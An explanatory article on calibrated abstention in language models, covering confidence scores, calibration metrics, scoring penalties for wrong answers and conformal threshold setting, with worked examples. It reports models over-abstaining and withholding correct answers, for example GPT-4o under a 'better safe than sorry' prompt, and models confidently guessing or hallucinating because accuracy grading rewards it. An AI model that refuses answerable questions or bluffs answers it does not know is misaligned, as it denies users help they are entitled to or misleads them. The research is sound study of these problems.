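# Output-stage methods for calibrated refusal and abstention in language and multimodal models

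## What abstention at the output stage means and how it is measured

A language model abstains when it declines to give a substantive answer. It might reply "I don't know", point out a false assumption in the question, or turn down a request for help with a crime. Developers want this behaviour because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and readers often cannot tell them apart. The idea is older than language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) traces it to Chow, who formalised the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases, and to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who studied it in deep neural classifiers.

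A system that abstains may withhold a correct answer, and one that abstains too often is of little use. Much of the research is therefore about how to withhold wrong answers while still giving correct ones. Many of the methods work at the output stage, which runs from the scores a model assigns to possible next words to the reply that the user sees. An abstention worded as a reply to the user is called a refusal.

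### From logits to a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a logit of 5, "Sydney" 4 and "Melbourne" 2, with every other token far behind. The probabilities are then about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

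A decoding rule picks the next token from these probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the common rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. A temperature setting divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises to 88%, although the model has no new information about Australia. Anyone who reads a probability as confidence therefore has to check the temperature. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step until it reaches a stopping point.

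A method can produce abstention at several points along this path. The simplest design lets the model write a candidate answer, computes a confidence score for it and withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. The score may come from the token probabilities. Terven and colleagues instead show the model its own candidate and compare the logits of the tokens "True" and "False". Other methods use the first token of the reply. A model with a special refusal token in its vocabulary either emits that token or starts to answer, so the decision depends on a single probability. A method can also adjust the probabilities of each later token, for example with a classifier that makes harmful continuations less likely. A filter can check the finished reply and replace it with a refusal. Developers can also train the model to abstain, which changes the weights that produce all the logits.

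Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly do not provide next-token probabilities, which limits outside developers to the settings the provider offers and to filters on the finished text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that an operator can move an external threshold at any time, whereas training ties a model to one rate of answering.

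Unlike output-stage methods, prompting changes the model's input text, and its effect can have little to do with the model's knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that merely adding an "Unknown" option caused substantial abstention. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations at some layer, so it acts before the logits are computed.

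### Three reasons to abstain

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025) examines abstention from the perspectives of the model's knowledge, the query and human values. The model may lack the knowledge it needs, so that it will probably get the question wrong even though an answer exists. The query may be unanswerable with the information available, as in an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) in which a dog owner asks how much Prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A request may also be harmful, in which case the system should not give a correct and complete answer.

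Wen and colleagues combine these considerations in a refusal function $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the query and $y$ the candidate answer. It takes three inputs between 0 and 1:

- $a(x)$, the degree to which the query has an answer at all;
- $c(x, y)$, the model's confidence in its candidate;
- $h$, the agreement of the query and the candidate with human values.

If any input is 0, $r$ equals 1 and the system abstains. If all of them are 1, $r$ equals 0 and the user sees the answer. In all other cases, the system's designer has to supply a rule, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds. Unlike separate thresholds, a weighted average lets high confidence make up for doubtful safety.

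The distinction matters because a confidence score mainly indicates missing knowledge. A model can be confident, and correct, about how to make a poison, and it can also be confident about a question that has no answer. Wen and colleagues therefore warn that answerability and human values are hard to express in terms of model confidence.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons are separate inside models too. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested eleven models on mathematics and code questions that break a formal rule, such as evaluating a Python expression that can only raise an error. They recorded each model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, before it wrote anything. A single direction in the space of hidden states separated possible from impossible questions with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.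 Yet the models often answered the impossible questions anyway. Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one that earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests. The average cosine between the two was 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore does not by itself teach a model to decline impossible ones. However, the average cosine rises to 0.240 if one keeps the features that answerable prompts have in common, and Du and Hu restrict their main claim to formal impossibility. They treat missing evidence and false premises as different problems, and acknowledge that models may abstain in other ways that the study did not measure.

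### Counting answers and abstentions

Suppose a model that always answers gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Its developers add a threshold, and the system now abstains on 300 questions. The model would have got 240 of these wrong and 60 right. That leaves 700 answers, of which 540 are right and 160 wrong.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 70%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, which falls from 40% without abstention to 22.9% (160 of 700). Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that prevented an error, here 80% (240 of 300). Abstention recall is the share of the errors the model would have made that the threshold stopped, here 60% (240 of 400). The false abstention rate is the share of questions the model would have got right on which the system abstained, here 10% (60 of 600).

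The table compares this system with two extremes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a common way to combine them into one number.

| Measure | Always answers | Uses the threshold | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 22.9% | undefined |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 80% | 40% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| F1 | 0% | 69% | 57% |
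| False abstention rate | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Right answers, of all questions | 60% | 54% | 0% |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Right minus wrong, of all questions | 20% | 38% | 0% |

A system that never answers has perfect abstention recall, and its F1 is not far below that of the useful system. Only coverage, the false abstention rate and the number of correct answers show that it is useless.

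A test made up only of questions the model should decline has the same limitation. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 such items, so the percentage correct was the percentage of abstentions, and a program that always abstained would have scored 100%. A separate 50-item test in the same paper included answerable items, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini needlessly declined 10% of those.

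Precision and recall also depend on what counts as a proper abstention. In the example, an abstention is proper if the model would have been wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues instead label each question as calling for abstention or not, regardless of what the model knows. If all 1,000 questions in the example have answers, all 300 abstentions are mistakes under this rule. Precision drops from 80% to zero and the false abstention rate rises from 10% to 30%, even though the system's behavior is the same.

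Wen and colleagues also use question labels, but their recall formula counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions. When a model doesn't know the answer to an answerable question, answering wrongly therefore lowers its recall, while abstaining lowers its precision.

Labeling questions by whether the model itself can answer them requires knowing what it would have answered when it abstains. If a threshold decides which answers to withhold, the evaluator can look at the withheld answers. A model trained to abstain produces no answer to look at, so Zhang and colleagues use the answers the model gave before that training.

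Measuring abstention also requires deciding which responses count as abstentions. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstentions, in which a model states that it cannot answer and then offers a guess.

### Measuring the confidence score

Every figure in the table applies to a single threshold. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) separates such figures from measures of ranking and calibration, which describe the confidence score itself. For example, suppose the score was 90% for each of the 700 answers the system gave and 40% for each of the 300 it withheld.

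AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. In the example, 90% of the right answers have the high score and 60% of the wrong answers have the low one, so the right answer has the higher score in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of pairs. Another 42% of pairs are ties, which add half of that, 21 percentage points, for an AUROC of 0.75. A score with no information gives 0.5.

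Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. It is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Among the 700 answers, confidence is 90% and accuracy is 77.1%, a gap of 12.9 points. Among the 300, confidence is 40% and accuracy is 20%, a gap of 20 points. ECE is therefore 0.7 × 12.9 + 0.3 × 20, or 15 points.

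Confidence scores can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every confidence leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change, but raises ECE to 22.5 points. Always predicting the average accuracy can push ECE towards zero, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Giving all 1,000 questions a score of 60% makes ECE exactly zero, but the AUROC is then 0.5 and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) evaluated 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found that good calibration did not necessarily mean good ranking of errors.

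The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example, the constant 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.240, while the miscalibrated but informative confidence score has one of 0.195. Terven and colleagues caution that the Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so an improvement does not by itself show better calibration.

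Reporting these measures takes little extra work when a benchmark already has a confidence score and a verdict for each answer. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public documentation for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They present their review as an illustration, not a survey of the field.

Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) summarises the whole trade-off, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it by ranking the answers by confidence, computing the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on up to the full set, and averaging these rates. The same approach works for models that pair images with text, as in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026).

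AURC depends partly on how often the model is right, so some researchers subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking. At 70% coverage, a perfect ranking in the example would withhold 300 wrong answers and leave 100 among the 700 given, so the risk would be 14.3% instead of the actual 22.9%.

An operator who has promised a particular error rate needs to check more directly whether the system meets it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses target calibration error for this. It tunes the threshold to a target risk, measures the risk on test questions, and averages the difference over a range of targets. For example, if the target risk is 20% and the measured risk is 22.9%, the difference is 2.9 points.

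### Comparing systems that answer at different rates

Systems are hard to compare when one answers more often than another. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.80% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Llama abstained on the remaining 31% or so, and Gemma on under 3%. These figures don't establish that Llama is better at identifying questions it can't answer, because Gemma might do as well if a threshold removed its least confident answers.

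Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first model gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also far fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). Neither comparison shows which model abstains better, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk at matched coverage, setting the adjustable system's threshold so that it answers as often as the fixed one.

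Leaderboards tend to use a single total. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), shown in the last row of the table above, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The threshold system scores 38 and the model that always answers scores 20. Zhang and colleagues observe that any such total puts a value on abstaining. The share of right answers over all questions counts an abstention as an error, the share of wrong answers counts it as a success, and the difference between the two places it halfway between an error and a success. The share of right answers alone would rank the threshold system below the model that always answers, while the other two totals would rank it above. Which ranking to trust depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

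## Pricing a wrong answer against no answer

The price of a wrong answer also determines when a system should abstain in the first place.

### The cutoff

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

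$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a cutoff of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. If there is no penalty, the cutoff is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Chow set out this kind of reject rule in 1970. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that the rule is optimal for a system that knows its own chance of being right.

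A penalty for wrong answers can also be written as a reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, then adding $c$ to every score and dividing by $1+c$ gives 1 for a right answer, $c/(1+c)$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75, a system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

In the 1,000-question example, the system that always answers scores 600 − 400$c$, and the system with a threshold scores 540 − 160$c$. The threshold removes 60 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so the system with it scores higher when $c$ exceeds 0.25.

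| Cost of a wrong answer | Cutoff | Always answers | Uses the threshold | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 540 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 380 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −600 | 60 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3,000 | −900 | 0 |

The rule works only if the confidence score is well calibrated, and the one in the example is not. An operator who trusted the 40% confidence score of the 300 withheld answers would release them at any penalty for a wrong answer below 0.67, although releasing them loses points at any penalty above 0.25. They would keep giving the other 700 answers, which had a confidence score of 90%, until the penalty reached 9, although abstaining on everything is better once it exceeds about 3.4.

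The derivation also assumes that a right answer is worth having, so it does not cover harmful requests.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set $c$ to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models that are identical except that, when unsure, Model A says it doesn't know and Model B guesses. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, Model B scores higher because some of its guesses are right. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a short proof that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

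The incentive is half of Kalai and colleagues' explanation for hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce. The other half is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data, so a model cannot learn them reliably. Later training could teach the model to express uncertainty about such facts, but developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, Kalai and colleagues found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

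OpenAI, where three of the four researchers work or have worked, gives an example in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). A table there compares OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model on accuracy alone, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 per wrong answer is enough to reverse the ranking. At a penalty of 1, both models score below zero and would score higher by abstaining on every question. The newer model was right on only about 46% of the questions it answered.

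Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with an added instruction telling the models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions. Abstaining had therefore lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones, so abstaining scores better than guessing if the penalty for a wrong answer is above roughly 0.1.

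### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which gives the model each question's scoring rule and the cutoff that follows from it. Under a closed rubric, the model sees only the question. An open rubric can also set the penalty for wrong answers to zero, in which case the model should guess.

To test which scoring rules would give a developer a reason to adopt a simple check against hallucination, they queried four models in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In this check, the model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows scores per 100 questions with and without the check.

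| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Right minus wrong, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Right minus wrong, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Under ordinary accuracy grading, the check lowers every model's score, by between 3 and 13 points. With open rubrics it raises every score.

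A hidden penalty of 1 already favours the check for all four models, so most of the change in incentive comes from the penalty itself rather than from the open rubric. Where the open rubric sets no penalty, the model uses the check to pick the better of its two answers and never abstains, so the small gains in that column come from a second attempt at the question.

Stating the penalty helped the models without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated cutoff rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

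### Whether models follow a stated price

In other experiments, models responded even less to the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked them to maximise their expected score. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting over 10% wrong, and their error rates barely changed as the penalty rose.

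GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. They computed its confidence in each answer from the token probabilities, after calibrating these on a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same questions again and told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. From the results they estimated the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out a small correction for difficulty, their estimate is

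$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with both quantities in per cent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would be indifferent when the threshold equalled its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was indifferent at a threshold of about 46%. With a threshold of 60%, it would therefore abstain more often than not on questions that it should answer. The formula also implies that below about 54% confidence it would usually abstain even at a threshold of zero.

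This caution also loses right answers. In another phase of the study, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to abstain without setting a threshold, and told it that it was "better … safe than sorry". Its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions, and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

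The weight on confidence was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B, where following the instructions exactly would give 1. Gemma hardly abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. In a separate experiment, they changed Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, and its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. Gemma's decisions therefore depend on an internal confidence signal, but the prompt's wording can determine whether an instructed threshold has any effect.

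*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to state its confidence and gives it payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when $p$ is above 70%. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to find out whether it had withheld a right answer. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects.

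| Model | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 71% | 44% → 32% | 12% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96% → 45% | 68% → 52% | 20% |

The first two columns of figures compare a plain question with the full prompt. The last column shows the share of right answers that the model withheld under the full prompt. If the models had accurately estimated their chances of being right and answered only when those chances were above 70%, fewer than 30% of the answers they gave would have been wrong. For all three models, more than 30% were wrong.

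The prompt was still much better than letting the model say "I don't know" when uncertain, which reduced Llama's coverage to 0.2%. The prompt's advantage over an external threshold was less consistent. When Zong and colleagues ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same number, the error rate was lower than with the prompt for GPT-5 mini (32% against 36%), about the same for Gemini, and higher for Llama (57% against 52%).

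Varying the payoffs shows that GPT-5 mini was not working out expected scores. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should raise the confidence needed to answer from 70% to over 99%, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at 42% to 43%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered that share to 29%. With that reward the model should never answer, because a right answer earns only 1, but it still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it had.

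Moon separated the effect of the cutoff's value from that of the prompt's wording. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' rule. At a cutoff of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. One version declined up to 40% of the questions at a low cutoff but answered them at a higher one, which a model with fixed beliefs would never do if it followed the rule.

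The models' poor knowledge of their own chances of being correct doesn't fully explain this. In a further test, Moon showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with the cutoff. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means the cutoff has no effect and 1 means perfect compliance.

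The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the cutoff, but they are much larger than Moon's, so size may explain part of the disagreement. Breaking the task into steps may also help. Moon cites an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs. Still, an operator who writes "abstain below 75%" in a prompt cannot assume that the model will apply that cutoff, even if it abstains more often.

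### Objections to the incentive account

Models respond weakly to a stated penalty, and Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Stating the penalty could still help indirectly, because Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics as a way to grade models, and grades influence what developers build next. A model that disregards the penalty scores badly, which gives its developer a reason to change the training. Mohamadi and colleagues found that putting the penalty into the training reward did change how often models abstained. The SimpleQA experiment shows only which method a scoring rule favours. Nobody retrained its four models, so the claim that new leaderboards would lead to better models remains a prediction.

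It is also unclear how much benchmarks influence developers' choices. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstains on half of SimpleQA and scores below an older model on accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure to guess. The survey of ten benchmarks documents how they grade but provides little evidence of how that grading affects companies' decisions. Mohamadi and colleagues identify a more direct incentive to guess in training itself. A common form of reinforcement learning gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing is never worse than abstaining during training, regardless of how benchmarks grade.

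OpenAI argues that greater accuracy won't eliminate the problem. It says accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find, and grading by accuracy will keep rewarding guesses on those questions. OpenAI also argues that one good hallucination test wouldn't be enough, because hundreds of accuracy tests would still reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt names a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. They suggest that closed rubrics with penalties suited to each question could test whether a model recognises the stakes without being told, for example that a mistake about an elevator's capacity is worse than one about an acronym. Someone would then have to decide how bad each mistake is, a difficulty that open rubrics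 avoid.

They also acknowledge that sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained is a simplification. A reply such as "I would guess 1962, but check" gives the reader both an answer and a warning, but a scoring rule with three outcomes has no score for that.

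## Choosing a confidence score and setting its threshold

Models often don't follow a confidence cutoff stated only in the prompt, so an operator may prefer to enforce it outside the model. This requires a confidence score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a threshold that keeps errors within an acceptable limit.

### Scores from an unchanged model

Trained decision modules can supply a confidence score, but several scores need only the model itself. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token, which suits multiple-choice questions because that token is the letter of an option. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar et al., 2025) applies the softmax to the logits of the options alone and bases its score on the highest probability. The options' probabilities add up to one, so the score can be high even if every option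 is wrong. In free text, the first token may be "The", whose probability has little to do with the fact that follows.

Sequence probability takes in the whole answer. It is the product of the token probabilities, which *SeSE* (2025) gives as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $s$ the answer and $s_i$ its $i$-th token. This score penalises length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 5-token answer gets 59% and a 20-token answer gets 12%. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives both answers 90%, but it can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a date to which the model gives 20%, while every other token has 99%. The plain score is 17%, and the length-normalised score is 91%. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*,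 found that the plain version always did at least as well as the normalised one in their experiments. Both versions have trouble with rewording, because many sentences can express the same fact and each gets only part of the probability.

The true-or-false check that Terven and colleagues use requires a second call to the model and gives a score called P(True). *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) defines this score as the probability of the token that stands for "True". If a provider hides token probabilities, the operator can ask several times and use the share of "true" verdicts, as *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) does. P(True) depends on how well the model checks its own work. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), Ou, Liang and colleagues found that it worked 11.57% better on Qwen3 models than on Llama 3.2 models, and 9.94% better on the larger models in each family than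 on the smaller ones.

A score based on agreement among samples does not require the model to assess itself. Kalai and colleagues used the smallest version, in which the model answers twice. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues take the answer at temperature zero, sample ten more at a temperature of 0.9, ask the model whether each one matches the first, and use the number of matches as the score. A variant that takes less compute uses a single prompt to ask how many of the ten match, then computes the expected number from the probabilities of the tokens "1", "2" and so on. The score is too high when a model is sure of a wrong answer and repeats it every time. It can also be low when every answer is right, for example when the model is asked to name a European capital.

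Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. A smaller language model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the score is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of meaning $c$. Suppose seven of ten samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia. If the other three all name Sydney, the entropy is 0.61, counting each sample equally and using natural logarithms. If they name Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, it is 0.94, although the share that agree on Canberra is 70% both times. Ten identical answers give zero. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts the entropy into a confidence that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls as entropy grows.

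Like agreement, semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also object that semantic entropy describes the spread of answers, not the particular answer the user would see. In the example, the entropy is the same whether the system shows "Canberra" or "Sydney".

The table gives the extra work for each question, assuming ten samples.

| Score | Extra work | Needs token probabilities |
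|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | None | Yes |
| Sequence probability | None | Yes |
| P(True) | One short call, or several without token probabilities | For the one-call version |
| Agreement | Ten more answers and one to ten comparison calls | For the cheaper variant |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers and up to 45 pairs to compare | Not if each sample counts equally |

### How the scores compare

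Sampling several answers to a question often makes it easier to tell which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on three models and three sets of factual questions, setting thresholds so that every system answered equally often. On average, 59.5% of the answers withheld using log-probability were wrong, compared with 84.6% using semantic entropy, which is computed from sampled answers. TruthRL, which trains the model itself to abstain, reached 84.3%. Semantic entropy was therefore about as good as TruthRL for deciding what to withhold, but TruthRL also improved the answers themselves.

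Ou and colleagues ranked 16 scores by their average performance on seven measures, using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that answered without writing out their reasoning. Deg and EigV ranked highest. Both are based on the similarity between every pair of sampled answers. Deg averages the similarities, and EigV uses them to estimate how many distinct meanings the answers contain. Sequence probability ranked just behind them and was the best of the scores that require only one pass. It is a reasonable choice when generating ten answers per question is impractical.

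The best score also depends on the questions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several scores on the small model Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. The table shows each score's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Perplexity here is the length-normalised sequence probability converted into an uncertainty measure.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
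|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SciQ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, probably because the model repeats those misconceptions consistently. P(True) is the best of the three scores on TruthfulQA and the worst on the other datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three scores are close to useless, and no choice of threshold would fix that. These results come from one small model, so they support testing scores on the intended questions more than they support any particular score.

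### Conformal calibration step by step

An operator who wants to limit errors to 10% could label some questions, try every threshold on them and pick the lowest that meets the limit. This tends to be slightly too lenient, because the threshold suits those particular questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues add a correction from conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples without assumptions about how the scores behave. It works as follows:

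1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers from the same source as the questions the system will face.
2. Run the model on each question, compute the confidence score and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. For a candidate threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would give. A withheld answer never counts as an error.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition below, where $\alpha$ is the error limit.
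5. In use, abstain whenever the score is below that threshold.

$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 stands for the next question. If that question comes from the same source as the $n$ labelled ones, it is as likely as any of them to get a wrong answer. A threshold that keeps errors to at most 10% of all $n+1$ questions therefore leaves the new question with at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer. The operator doesn't yet know whether the new answer will be wrong, so the rule assumes that it will be. That assumption can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers.

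In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) state the rule for any loss that cannot increase as the threshold tightens, replacing the added 1 with the largest possible loss. An operator can apply the rule to any confidence score, including the probability of a refusal token.

Take 500 labelled questions and a 10% limit. The condition is (errors + 1)/501 ≤ 0.10, which allows at most 49 wrong answers. Suppose the operator tries four thresholds and gets these results:

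| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | (Errors + 1)/501 | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 320 | 71 | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| 0.6 | 285 | 58 | 11.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.7 | 250 | 49 | 9.98% | 19.6% |
| 0.8 | 190 | 31 | 6.4% | 16.3% |

The rule selects 0.7. The system then answers half the questions, and 19.6% of its answers are wrong. The guarantee of at most 10% errors still holds, because it covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the 250 on which the system abstained. A user who thinks it applies only to the answers shown would underestimate their error rate by almost half.

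The same rule cannot simply limit the share of the model's given answers that are wrong, because that share can rise as the threshold rises. If 49 of 250 given answers were wrong (19.6%) and raising the threshold withheld ten correct ones, 49 of the remaining 240 would be wrong (20.4%).

The rule also needs at least nine labelled questions to meet a 10% limit, because with fewer, the added 1 alone exceeds the limit at any threshold. A 1% limit needs at least 99.

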